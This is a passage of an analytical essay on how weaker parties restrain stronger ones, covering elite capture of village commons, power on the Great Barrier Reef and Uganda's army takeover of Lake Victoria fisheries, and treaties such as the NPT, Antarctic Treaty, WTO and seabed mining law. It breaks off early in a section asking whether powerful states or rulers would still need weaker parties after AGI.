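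The funder could rely less on detection by paying 40 first and 60 later. The leader then has more to lose, so a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to keep him honest with the first payment. But he will still steal from the second payment, which is now the larger one. If he behaves as expected, the villagers receive 44 in total, compared with 50 under equal payments.

Competition between funders is the main weakness of the remedy. If a leader who loses his funding has an even chance of finding another donor offering as much, the expected penalty falls by half. In the example with payments of 40 and 60, he would then stay honest only if he were certain to be caught. Donors who all want successful projects in the same district may therefore protect the leaders each would like to discipline.

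Villagers may also decline to report him. They would receive 12 from the second payment even if he stole most of it, and nothing if the funder left. The penalty falls on them as well as on him, so the funder also needs information from people who would not lose money if the theft were reported.

### How outsiders choose local partners

Every outside remedy requires choosing somebody in the village to work with, and being chosen can make that person more powerful. Jesse Ribot has made this a central objection to how governments and donors decentralise. *Choosing Democracy* (Ribot, 2017) lists customary chiefs, non-governmental organisations, project committees and user groups among the bodies that take part in forest management without representing the local population.

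If a ministry gives a chief control of logging permits, people who want to cut trees must stay on good terms with him. People running later projects will see him as the obvious person to consult. Ribot argues that such choices can strengthen unelected rulers and weaken democracy, especially where no representative body oversees them. Involving many organisations does not solve the problem, because "pluralism without representation favors the most organized and powerful groups". Ribot recommends that outsiders work through bodies that answer to the whole population, such as elected local governments.

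U4 similarly warns that donors may not see local power relations clearly and can reinforce traditional elites or local organisations run by a single person. This complicates Persha and Andersson's finding that outside involvement was associated with less capture on average in the forests they studied, because an organisation that picked the wrong partner could increase capture.

Ribot's objection also raises doubts about what the forest studies compare. Anne Larson reviewed research on forest decentralisation in about 20 countries and found that governments rarely decentralised democratically, keeping much of the power, resources and benefits at the centre. Some of the capture that researchers attribute to local control may therefore come from reforms that gave selected local people an office without making them answerable to the people they governed.

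However, elections don't fully prevent capture. The Indonesian studies found formal leaders favouring their own families, and in Bardhan and Mookherjee's model an elected local government is still open to capture if many voters are uninformed. The Paonta Sahib reform worked through elected panchayat heads, as Ribot would presumably prefer, but it also gave them more power because every application for timber now had to go through them. Inspections and open assemblies limited how they could use this power, but the forest officer had to keep organising both.

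Outsiders began most of the successful remedies here. That may partly reflect which cases researchers hear about, since nobody writes a project report when villagers quietly stop a headman from stealing. For comparison, the table also includes the tail-enders' refusal to work, which is a check from within the village.

| Remedy | Who must apply it | Does it need a party stronger than the local elite? |
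|---|---|---|
| Refusal to work | Ordinary members | No, but the elite must need their labour |
| Organised opposition | The excluded members | Not to continue, if they have a secure income; in Bandipur the state granted the resource and could take it back |
| Help in organising the group | An outside organisation | Not always, but the organisation must be independent of the elite |
| Published accounts and monitoring | Members, with access to the records | Usually, to make leaders disclose and repay |
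| Shares set by need, with open allocation | The agency that controls the resource | Yes |
| Reserved seats | Whoever controls membership rules | Yes, if the present members refuse |
| Payment in instalments | A funder | Yes, in money; the leader must have no equally good funder to turn to |
| Appeal to a higher government | Courts or officials | Yes, and the elite must not have captured them too |

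## Whether many centres restrain the strongest or conceal them

Most remedies for elite capture in a village need some authority outside the village. A large fishery or reef usually has several such authorities with overlapping powers, and the strongest may be the one people need protection from.

Supporters of polycentric governance expect overlapping authorities to help weaker parties win sometimes, because a party that loses before one authority can turn to another. Critics expect many centres to conceal the influence of the strong. If they are right, it should be hard to tell who is responsible for a decision, and the system's goals should drift towards what its most powerful members want. Both could happen in the same system, so it matters who benefits from each.

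### Three kinds of power on the Great Barrier Reef

Tiffany Morrison, who studies environmental governance at James Cook University in Australia, has worked with colleagues to make power in polycentric systems easier to see. In *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (2017), Morrison, Adger and colleagues reviewed research on climate, forests, coasts, cities and water. They found that researchers had paid far more attention to how organisations were connected than to which of them had power over the others.

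"The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance" distinguishes three kinds of power. Power by design is formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and allocate money. Pragmatic power is the discretion people use when they interpret and carry out those rules. Framing power is the ability to shape what others regard as the problem. On a canal, the assembly that sets the water shares has power by design. A gatekeeper who overlooks his friends' thefts has pragmatic power. An engineer who convinces everyone that the canal's problem is leaks, when it is really unequal shares, has framing power.

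Two years later, *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, by Morrison, Adger and colleagues, described all three on Australia's Great Barrier Reef.

| Kind of power | On the reef | Where researchers can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| By design | The national government sets conservation rules in agreement with the state of Queensland, and a UNESCO World Heritage listing reinforces them. | Laws, budgets and staff numbers |
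| Pragmatic | Officials sympathetic to industry use their discretion to avoid applying the rules to new and continuing threats. | Interviews and long periods of observation |
| Framing | Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media present regulation, scientists and campaigners as obstacles to economic development. | Public debate and the wording of key documents |

Someone who read only the laws would probably conclude that the reef was well protected. The three kinds of power also affect one another. The campaign against regulation built public support for repealing laws on coastal development, land clearing and renewable energy, so groups without lawmaking authority could pressure lawmakers.

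Morrison and her colleagues argue that having many institutions can protect a system but can also hide this sort of manipulation. They describe two possible results. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change, until the rules no longer deal with the main threats. In conversion, new goals replace the original ones. Suppose a new port needs approval from three agencies, which check its effects on shipping, fishing and water quality. Each might find the harm within its own limits and approve the port without breaking any rule, although the combined harm kills the coral. Each agency could then blame the other two for the damage.

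The reef case fits the critics' prediction fairly well, since officials left the rules unused as threats grew. It is weaker evidence that having many authorities caused this neglect, because officials in a single agency can neglect their duties too. Morrison and colleagues compared the reef with a European law on river basins and an international forest scheme, but all three systems were polycentric, so the comparison cannot show whether a single authority would have done better.

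### How the army took over Lake Victoria

*Polycentric to monocentric governance* (Mudliar, 2020) uses Morrison's three kinds of power to explain how the fisheries of Lake Victoria, which Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania share, came under central control. The fisheries had a formal polycentric structure in which local bodies could share power with central governments, but higher officials took over or dismantled those bodies, justifying this by saying that they lacked capacity. Links between the levels either cost too much to use or were deliberately kept from working, which made it hard to share information, settle disputes or hold anyone to account. When a ministry withholds information from a local committee, it contributes to the committee's lack of capacity.

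The steps are clearest in Uganda, which has 43 per cent of the lake. *From Co-Operation to Coercion in Fisheries Management* (Mpomwenda, Tómasson and colleagues, 2023) traces them from 2003, when Uganda introduced co-management, in which government and fishers share responsibility. By 2014 its part of the lake had 409 Beach Management Units, local bodies elected by fishers. The units had little money and weak political support. Bribery and illegal fishing were widespread, and by 2015 exports of Nile perch, the lake's most valuable catch, had fallen to half their 2006 peak.

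In November 2015, with an election approaching, President Yoweri Museveni suspended the units and took power away from the government's local fisheries officers. The following summer he toured the lake and told fishermen that they had destroyed it. Kwiizera Fred, who owned several boats in the town of Kasensero, stood up and criticised him. *Fishermen fight to survive on the world's second largest lake* (Jacobson, 2019) reports that Fred expected to be punished but was invited to the president's residence. He and five other fishers told Museveni that smugglers were taking illegally caught fish into neighbouring Congo, where rebel groups were based. Fred asked Museveni to send the army, which he expected to be less corrupt than Uganda's other institutions.

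Soldiers of a new Fisheries Protection Unit began work in February 2017. An association dominated by commercial Nile perch fishers nominated two people at every major landing site to report illegal fishing. Its members gave money, and some commercial fishers lent boats and engines. Mpomwenda and colleagues note that others have identified this association as one of the main forces behind the suspension of the elected units. They say the change happened quickly because the government, not the fishers, had kept the power to alter the system.

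The main fishing laws did not change when the army arrived, but soldiers enforced them much more strictly. The laws suited large boats and banned fishing from any vessel under 8.5 metres. In three and a half years the soldiers confiscated 27,880 vessels, about four fifths of them paddled boats less than 6 metres long. They also seized larger boats that carried illegal gear, but army officers said their owners could get them back by paying a fine.

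The soldiers took about 22,000 of the small boats, but the number of paddled boats on the lake fell by only 8,800, so many poor fishers evidently replaced what they lost. The share of Uganda's Nile perch landed by paddled boats was falling well before the army came, but it fell faster afterwards. It was just over half in 2005, 35 per cent in 2015 and about 13 per cent in 2021.

In Kasensero, Jacobson found that both rich and poor people had lost illegal nets. The rich could buy legal ones, but the poor often went broke. One man said soldiers had burned down his house because of nets that were not his. A Ugandan journalist documented deaths during army raids and accused soldiers of unlawful killings, which the government denied.

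Some of this might be easier to defend if the fishery had recovered, but Mpomwenda and colleagues found no lasting gain in catches or exports over the co-management years. Many people in Kasensero did report better catches, and exports in 2019 were 60 per cent higher than at the end of co-management, but exports then fell to their lowest point in 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic. Motorised boats with gillnets caught 1.8 kilograms per net panel for each hour of fishing in 2021, down from 3 in 2015, which suggests there were too many of these boats. These results are uncertain because the researchers lacked catch data for 8 of the 17 years they studied.

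*Analysis of Power in Lake Victoria's Fisheries* (2019) found that fishers and local governments had lost power in all three countries, so one president's decisions do not fully explain what happened on the lake. They lost power even though official policy favoured sharing it. Soldiers, police and coast guards had become highly influential, although the policy gave them no recognised role.

### Who could turn to another authority

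When local officials failed Fred, he appealed to a stronger authority, as polycentrists hope people will, and got what he asked for. But he owned several boats and could stand up to a president in public, while the fishers who paddled their own boats had more to fear from the remedy than from the officials.

The fishing communities could seek help from other authorities, at least in principle. According to SeafoodSource's *Uganda's parliament halts anti-IUU operation by military unit after human rights violations*, parliament stopped the unit's work over alleged abuses against fishing communities. Business Focus (2026) reported legal analysts' view that many of the unit's actions went beyond its powers under the fisheries act, which provides for a civilian enforcement body. Before the 2026 elections, opposition candidates promised to dismantle the unit. Soldiers still police the lake, even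 though parliament, the law and elections are formally strong checks.

Museveni did respond to complaints in December 2025. Local committees had worked beside the soldiers since the elected units ended, and fishermen accused the committees of extortion. Museveni disbanded them and told senior officers to form new ones. Odyek reports in *Museveni disbands lake landing site committees, renames Fisheries Protection Unit* that the unit became the 155 Marines Battalion, under the command of the army's marines brigade.

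A fisherman quoted in Daily Monitor's *Govt to restore L Victoria control to local fishermen* claimed that the soldiers had often chosen the members of the old committees. If so, the committees lost their positions over abuses by people the army had picked, while the army kept its role. This is the closest the Ugandan case comes to the blurred responsibility that critics predict. Museveni announced the takeover itself, so it was not concealed.

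The plan for the new committees reserves places for women and young people, and it would restrain the largest owners by limiting each fisherman to ten boats at a landing site. But the chairperson must own a boat, and army authorities oversee the vetting of members. In June 2026 the general who had supervised the committees' formation was still announcing fishing rules. Ssekidde's *UPDF announces strict reforms on fishing* (2026) reports his warning that people caught with illegal gear could face up to seven years in prison. That October, allAfrica's *Government Moves to Return Fisheries Management to Fishermen* (2026) reported that regulations to give the committees some responsibilities were ready to go to Cabinet.

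A small incident fits the polycentrists' prediction better. allAfrica's *UPDF Marine Arrests Two Police Officers, Two Others Over Lake Victoria Robberies* (2026) reports that soldiers arrested four people, including two serving police officers, accused of robbing fishermen and other lake users. If the accusations are true, one authority protected fishers from members of another. But the army was already stronger than the police, and the fishers have no comparable force to call on if soldiers rob them.

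### Where another authority did help

Indonesia's forests offer a more hopeful case. REDD+, a scheme under the United Nations climate convention, rewards developing countries for reducing emissions from forest loss. UN bodies, the World Bank, national governments, companies and campaign groups all have some influence over it. But across the participating countries, national governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders have got round its safeguards for indigenous communities. Where people had no secure right to their land, these more powerful parties used that to take the carbon rights and payments.

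But Morrison and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of Indonesia by Astuti and McGregor, in which local non-governmental organisations used the programme's design to win more secure land rights for indigenous groups. The international programme presumably gave these organisations some leverage, because a government that wants the programme's money and approval has a reason to listen to them. The government also could not abolish the programme's international sponsors the way Museveni had abolished the elected units.

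The indigenous groups had organisations to act for them, which many weak parties lack. Suppose five offices could each approve a claim to a forest, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. A company that can afford to approach all five has an 83 per cent chance of at least one approval, while a village that can afford to approach only one has a 30 per cent chance. Adding offices therefore widens the gap unless somebody helps the village to use them. Morrison and colleagues report that powerful organisations in Indonesia also influenced the scheme by controlling how information passed between levels of government, which most others could not afford to do.

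Rules designed to spread power can have a similar weakness. On Brazil's river basin committees, a member may represent any one group of water users for at most two years. Well-connected members have stayed on by arranging to represent a different group each time their term ended. This reduced other people's chances of a seat but kept experienced members on the committees.

California can use a formal rule to restrain the more powerful federal government. A national law of 1972 requires federal agencies to keep their coastal activities, including building projects and permits, consistent with the state's own programme. The state can therefore rely on the rule rather than on each agency's goodwill. This protection is limited because Congress, which passed the law, could repeal it.

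### The shadow of hierarchy

Congress is an example of what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, a higher authority that can intervene in a system of apparently independent bodies. Its presence can affect what they agree on even if it does nothing.

In the earlier canal bargain, the head-ender could get 5 alone and the tail-ender nothing, so they divided a net 8 into 6.5 and 1.5. Suppose that if they fail to agree, a government will impose a clumsy rule that neither can escape and that leaves each with 3. Those become their fallback payoffs, and they now settle on 4 each. The government never has to act, so a visitor might credit the equal shares to the farmers' own institutions. The threat of intervention helps the weaker farmer only if the government would take his side. If it would instead impose a rule that gave the head-ender 7 and the tail-ender nothing, they would settle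 on 7.5 and 0.5.

Morrison and colleagues say this shadow hangs over the Great Barrier Reef, European rivers, REDD+ and many federal systems. In Australia's Murray–Darling river basin, the national government intervened directly. Four states and a federal territory shared control of the basin, where irrigation had long exceeded sustainable limits. The national government used its power to implement treaties, in this case an international wetlands agreement, to impose a new law and override political manoeuvring by the states and others. The states also depended on its money. Control of the basin has since become more centralised in an effort to cope better with climate change.

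The Australian government used its position to limit overuse, while Uganda's used its own to clear small boats off a lake. Morrison and colleagues think commons researchers have tended to notice only harmful uses of power from above. They cite Benjamin Sovacool's work on energy and climate programmes in Denmark, Brazil, Bangladesh and China, which succeeded partly because a central state was willing to tax, regulate and invest.

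This leads them to suggest, as a question for research rather than a finding, that different problems may suit different degrees of centralisation. Highly decentralised systems may work best where people agree on the solution and have roughly equal power, as with pollution from a known pipe. Highly centralised polycentric systems, which still have several authorities but give the centre much more weight, may suit new problems such as climate change, where people disagree and power is very unequal.

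The case for a strong centre has some merit, because equal bodies that must agree may never agree to anything that hurts their strongest member. But where power is very unequal, the strongest member is also the most likely to run the centre. In Uganda's fishery, rich and poor users had conflicting interests, and centralisation made the poor users worse off. The argument also conflates conserving fish with protecting people. A strong centre might save a fishery and still drive out its poorest fishers, so evidence that it conserves fish would not settle whether it protects them.

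In 2017, Morrison and colleagues also raised the possibility of giving the weakest members a veto so they could block rules that would hurt them. But most of the rules that hurt small fishers on Lake Victoria were already law, and a veto would have made those rules harder to repeal if large owners had one too. A veto also does not restrain a president who acts by directive.

### Whether such systems were ever polycentric

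Polycentrists can reply that the Ugandan system was never polycentric, because one member could override the rest. Morrison and colleagues similarly exclude hierarchy from their definition of a polycentric system. They call a nested system with a dominant central government "multilevel", even if it gives local bodies a great deal to do. By that standard, Uganda had only lent some of its authority to the Beach Management Units, and their end shows what can happen to a multilevel system.

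The reply is reasonable, but polycentrists would have to apply the same test to their successes. If Lake Victoria does not count as polycentric because it had a dominant government, then neither do Denmark's energy programmes or many well-run fisheries and canals in countries with strong central states.

The strict definition is also hard to reconcile with Elinor Ostrom's remedy for local tyranny, which needs a larger government able to overrule a village elite. A narrower definition avoids this problem by letting one authority correct another on limited grounds, as the district court in the canal example could overrule the assembly on a point of law. It still rules out an authority that can abolish the others or ignore them whenever it likes.

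Researchers could then judge independence in advance. For each authority in a system, they would record who can dissolve it, who pays for it, and who carries out its decisions when the most powerful member objects. The answers would give each system a degree of independence, since most real systems fall between the extremes. If the theory is right, systems whose authorities are more independent should survive more takeover attempts. In 2014, before anything had happened, Uganda's 409 elected units would have scored badly on the first question and not much better on the other two. California's coastal programme would have scored higher, but would have lost marks for depending on an act of Congress.

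A theory that passed this test would still have some content, but it would be much less useful to a weak party than it first appeared. It would predict protection only where the strongest member already could not dissolve the other authorities, cut off their money or disregard their decisions. It would leave unexplained how those authorities became that independent. Calling the system polycentric does not explain this, and neither does setting up more committees, since Uganda's government could still do without the 409 it had set up.

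## Whether weaker states have bound stronger ones

Treaties are the nearest thing to a historical record of very unequal parties trying to restrain one another without a ruler. States raise their own taxes, command their own police and do not owe their existence to the other parties to their treaties. Uganda's government could dissolve the elected committees on its part of Lake Victoria, for example, but it cannot dissolve Kenya's government. States are also extremely unequal, and no authority above them can make the strongest keep a promise.

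Elinor Ostrom and Robert Keohane, a political scientist who studies cooperation between states, explored how such cooperation resembles the management of village commons. *Local commons and global interdependence* (Keohane and Ostrom, 1995) brought together research on very large and very small shared resources. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and the users of some small commons are in much the same position. A later paper, *Local and Global Governance and the Challenge of Heterogeneity*, argues that their agenda leads to a research programme on the differences among members.

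The likeness between villagers and states is limited because village rules bind everyone who lives there, whether or not they agreed, while a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. A strong state can therefore stay out until the others offer it special terms. Farmers at the tail of an old canal also have labour that those at the head need, but a small state may have nothing that a great power needs. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), counted large resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage.

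Four agreements give some idea of how much this matters. For each, we can ask who wrote the rules, who gave something up, what the strongest state kept, and what happened when it wanted to leave.

### Five states that kept their weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, sets unequal obligations for its members. It recognises the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China as nuclear states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, these members get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise by all members, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

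The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-nuclear states pressed for its disarmament promise, but the promise has no deadline. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty can also block an amendment, so all five belong to what Ostrom calls K, the minimum coalition needed to change the rules.

The non-nuclear states had their best chance to enforce the promise in 1995, when the treaty's first 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely as part of a package that called for a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but the United States and China never ratified it and it has not taken effect. The Middle East zone has not been established either.

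This is much like the poor farmer's promise to pay his rich neighbour every season for an equal rule. Once the extension was permanent, the nuclear states had less reason to do what they had promised, because the others could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. That threat was probably never very strong. If a lapse would do 5 units of harm to a great power and 10 to a small state with a dangerous neighbour, the great power can expect the small state to vote for renewal whatever it gets in return.

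In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice over their failure to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the court declined to hear the remaining three.

Members also hold a review conference about every five years. Its final document requires unanimous approval, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that members last adopted one in 2010. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

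The NPT Review Conference failed for the third time in a row on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus on an eight-page draft and did not put it forward. An important obstacle was a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards.

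Iran could block a document as easily as the United States could, but its membership in the nonproliferation treaty had not protected it from attack. Negotiators had also weakened the demands on the strongest states. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they cut a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. They also cut criticism of North Korea, so the strongest states were not the only ones to benefit.

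Viet called a third failed review conference "disastrous for this regime". The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the country's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, is less inclined to see a general breakdown. He notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. The treaty remains in force, and its parties' obligations are unchanged.

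None of the five has needed to leave, since they can keep their weapons as members. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

### The Antarctic club

Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They agreed to keep military bases, nuclear explosions and radioactive waste off the continent, and to open their stations to one another's inspectors. Seven of the twelve already claimed territory there. Under Article IV, states keep their existing claims but cannot strengthen them or make new ones while the treaty lasts. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, and kept whatever grounds they had for making them later.

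This was a good deal for a country like New Zealand, which could not have kept a superpower out of its claim by force. Each superpower gave up a possible military site but also denied it to the other.

States outside the original group gained less from the Antarctic Treaty. Any member of the United Nations can join, but only the consultative parties take part in decisions, which they make by consensus. These parties are the original twelve members and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, which is expensive.

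In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, argued at the United Nations that Antarctica belonged to all humanity and that a few states had no right to manage it. The General Assembly took up the question the following year and later passed resolutions critical of the treaty's members, but most members refused to take part in the votes, and the resolutions were not binding.

In 1983 the consultative parties admitted India and Brazil to their group and let lower-tier members attend meetings as observers. They admitted China in 1985. India had sent its own expeditions and might have been admitted without Malaysia's campaign. Either way, Malaysia lost the allies best able to lead a rival arrangement. It joined the treaty in 2011 as a lower-tier member.

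Weaker members had more success over mining. In 1988 the consultative parties adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. It needed the support of the states with territorial claims, and two of them, Australia and France, refused to ratify it in 1989. They pressed for a ban instead. The United States resisted, but the parties signed a ban in 1991 with no end date.

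The United States got a way out of the ban on mining in Antarctica. From 2048 any consultative party can call a conference to review the ban, and if members adopt a change that has not taken effect within three years, a dissatisfied state can withdraw. Still, two middle powers had stopped a plan that the United States, the strongest member, supported, and had helped persuade it to accept a ban it had opposed. States gave up little by accepting the ban, because nobody knew of a deposit in Antarctica worth the cost of mining.

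### Equal vetoes in trade talks

World trade rules have constrained strong states more. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) dates from 1947, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded it in 1995. Both have relied on consensus, so any member, large or small, can in principle block a decision.

Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, compared this principle with what happened in successive rounds of talks. Members launched the rounds by bargaining within the rules, which tends to produce fairly balanced agreements that leave nobody worse off. When they closed the rounds and created the binding law, powerful states used leverage from outside the rules, and the results were lopsided and could leave some members worse off. Steinberg called consensus in these talks "organized hypocrisy". He thought powerful states kept it partly because it gave them information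 they could use in setting the agenda.

*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) traces leverage in trade negotiations to market size. In GATT's early years the United States accounted for about 65 per cent of its members' combined output, and American officials had drafted the agreement. Poorer members still gained, because large countries cut tariffs in exchange for cuts by other large countries, and a most-favoured-nation rule made them extend the lower tariffs to every member. A small country could therefore sell more abroad without opening its own market. The large countries were like Olson's big landowner, whose repairs to the dam also water her neighbours' fields.

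By the late 1980s the United States and the European Community wanted concessions in return, including stronger patent rules and access to markets for services. In October 1991 the journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan, in *U.S., EC AND GATT VERSUS SOUTH?*, reported that observers believed the two had privately agreed on the outlines of a final deal. According to Steinberg, they then settled on a plan they called "the power play", in which they would leave the old GATT and sign a legally separate agreement with the same substance. Only states that accepted all the new rules would get its benefits, and the rest would lose guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

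A small country could still veto changes to the old agreement, but it would no longer guarantee access to the markets that mattered most. Developing countries therefore accepted rules that most of them had previously refused. This is a clear case of what Gruber called go-it-alone power. Pauwelyn (2005) notes in *The Transformation of World Trade* that all but two of the WTO's more than thirty agreements bound all 148 members.

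The large powers did not control the new organisation for long. Developing countries had often failed to stay united in earlier talks, because a rich country could offer one of them a concession to drop a joint demand. They began to bundle issues, so that a country that cared about cotton would also support one that cared about medicines. A rich country then had to offer each member more to break up the group. Steinberg found that these coalitions had repeatedly vetoed American and European proposals since 1995, though they could not force through their own. He attributed the change to better organisation among the poorer countries rather than to their economic growth, since their markets were still comparatively small.

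The WTO also gave weaker members a dispute system in which a losing state could no longer block a ruling by itself, as it could under GATT. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The United States had pushed for a more automatic system because it expected to break the rules less often than others. It later objected that the appeal judges were making law and proposed letting the parties to a case remove passages from draft rulings, but developing countries blocked the proposal.

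The consensus rule that had protected the appeals body from reform also allowed a single member to disable it. The United States eventually used the same veto to block new appeal judges as the old ones' terms ran out, and in December 2019 the body became too small to hear cases. A losing state could then leave a dispute unresolved by appealing.

### Mining outside the seabed treaty

Poorer states had much more influence over the first rules for the deep seabed. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, treats minerals beneath international waters as the common heritage of mankind and puts an International Seabed Authority (ISA) in charge of mining them. Its original terms limited production and required companies to share their technology. The United States voted against the convention. In 1980 Congress had already passed a law that let the government license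 US citizens to mine.

Other industrial states also disliked the terms, and in 1994 governments rewrote them. They removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer, and reserved a seat on the ISA's council for the world's largest economy if it joined. Most industrial states joined. The United States obtained many of the changes it wanted but did not join, so it took on none of the obligations.

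Some benefits for poorer states survived. A company from an industrial state that applies to explore for metal-rich nodules generally has to identify an area big enough for two mines, and the ISA reserves half of it for developing countries. Nauru and Tonga have sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, to explore reserved areas.

In early 2025, while the ISA's mining code was still unfinished, that firm turned to the American law. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that the United States claims a right to license mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits, and the firm's American subsidiary applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed.

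In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, allowed firms to apply for exploration and mining together. The Metals Company welcomed the change in *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026). Its new application covered about 65,000 square kilometres. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*, the firm expected the process to finish by the end of March 2027. On 9 November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the firm now expected a decision by mid-December. At least one other company has an application under way (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

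The most immediate legal obstacle came from inside the United States. On 30 September two conservation groups, one of them from Hawaii, sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application without publishing the relevant studies. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the agency broke the procedural rules of the American mining law. A win for the groups could delay a licence, but it would not give the ISA any authority over the United States.

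### What keeps a strong state in

Some of this restraint has lasted for decades. Antarctica has had no military bases for more than sixty years. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain part of that, but the NPT probably helped by giving each non-nuclear state some assurance that its neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either. A small state that cannot afford an arms race gains a great deal from such assurance, even under rules that favour the great powers.

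The disarmament promise has a weaker record. Geo News reports that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025. But most of that fall came from the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, which hold about 90 per cent of the remaining warheads.

A strong state may keep a rule simply because it loses little by doing so. It is better evidence of restraint if the state changes course because weaker states can hurt it. Two WTO disputes come close to testing this. In 2005 Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies, and Antigua and Barbuda won one against American limits on online gambling. The WTO later authorised both to retaliate. Brazil could threaten sanctions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. Antigua could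 retaliate for only $21 million a year, and more than a decade after its victory it still had no settlement.

The two cases involved the same strong state and the same court, so Brazil's greater capacity to retaliate is a likely explanation for their different outcomes. Another possible explanation is that American politicians find it harder to compromise on gambling than on cotton. Brazil's success was also incomplete, because the payments let the United States keep its subsidies for the time being.

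### Rules the strong did not choose

Treaties may make strong states look more restrained than they are, because strong states often stay out of treaties they dislike. "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, makes the related argument that states complied with most treaties partly because those treaties asked for little that the states would not have done anyway. Suppose weak states want 100 rules and the great powers will accept only 20, which require almost no change in their behaviour. If the powers keep all 20, a researcher who looks only at treaties they joined will find perfect compliance, although the weak states have not restrained anybody.

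In 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it places no legal duty on the governments that own these weapons. Its supporters may still hope that it will make nuclear weapons less respectable over time.

Selection cannot explain everything, because a state may join an agreement willingly and later find that it harms its interests. The United States lost many WTO cases and tolerated the Appellate Body for more than twenty years before disabling it. Weaker members gained two decades of fairly independent rulings, a substantial benefit, but could not preserve the system once the strongest member turned against it. The Antarctic mining ban has not faced a comparable test, and probably will not until someone finds a deposit that would be profitable to mine.

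The seabed rules may be tested sooner. The Law of the Sea Convention forbids its members to recognise mining claims made outside it, so they could refuse to buy or process metal that a company mines under an American permit. Nauru's refusal would hardly matter to the company. China, Japan and the European Union could hurt the company far more by closing their markets to the metal, but they would have to decide that the common rules were worth a dispute with the United States.

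## Whether the strong would still need the weak after AGI

If China, Japan and the European Union refused to buy American seabed metal, they would have some leverage over the company that mined it, because it needs customers. Weaker parties that restrained a stronger one have often had this kind of leverage. Farmers at the tail of a canal could withhold their labour, and Brazil could threaten the United States with expensive trade sanctions. After AGI, the strongest party might not need anything the others could withhold.

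A pessimist could turn this worry into an argument:

1. Unequal parties share rules fairly only where the strong need the weak or fear them.
2. AGI removes the need for the labour, taxes and military service of the weak.
3. The leading power may then outgrow the others until it has no reason to fear them.
4. No higher authority exists to correct it.
5. So restraint would last only on the strongest party's terms.

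The conclusion follows only if the first premise has no important exceptions and "the weak" are the same people throughout. Both conditions are doubtful. The second premise is mainly about citizens and their own government, while the third is about countries that fall behind another country.

### Rulers who do not need their people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives a blunt version of the first premise. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting.

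States funded by oil or minerals offer a partial test, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and each spent decades under one autocrat who took power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109.

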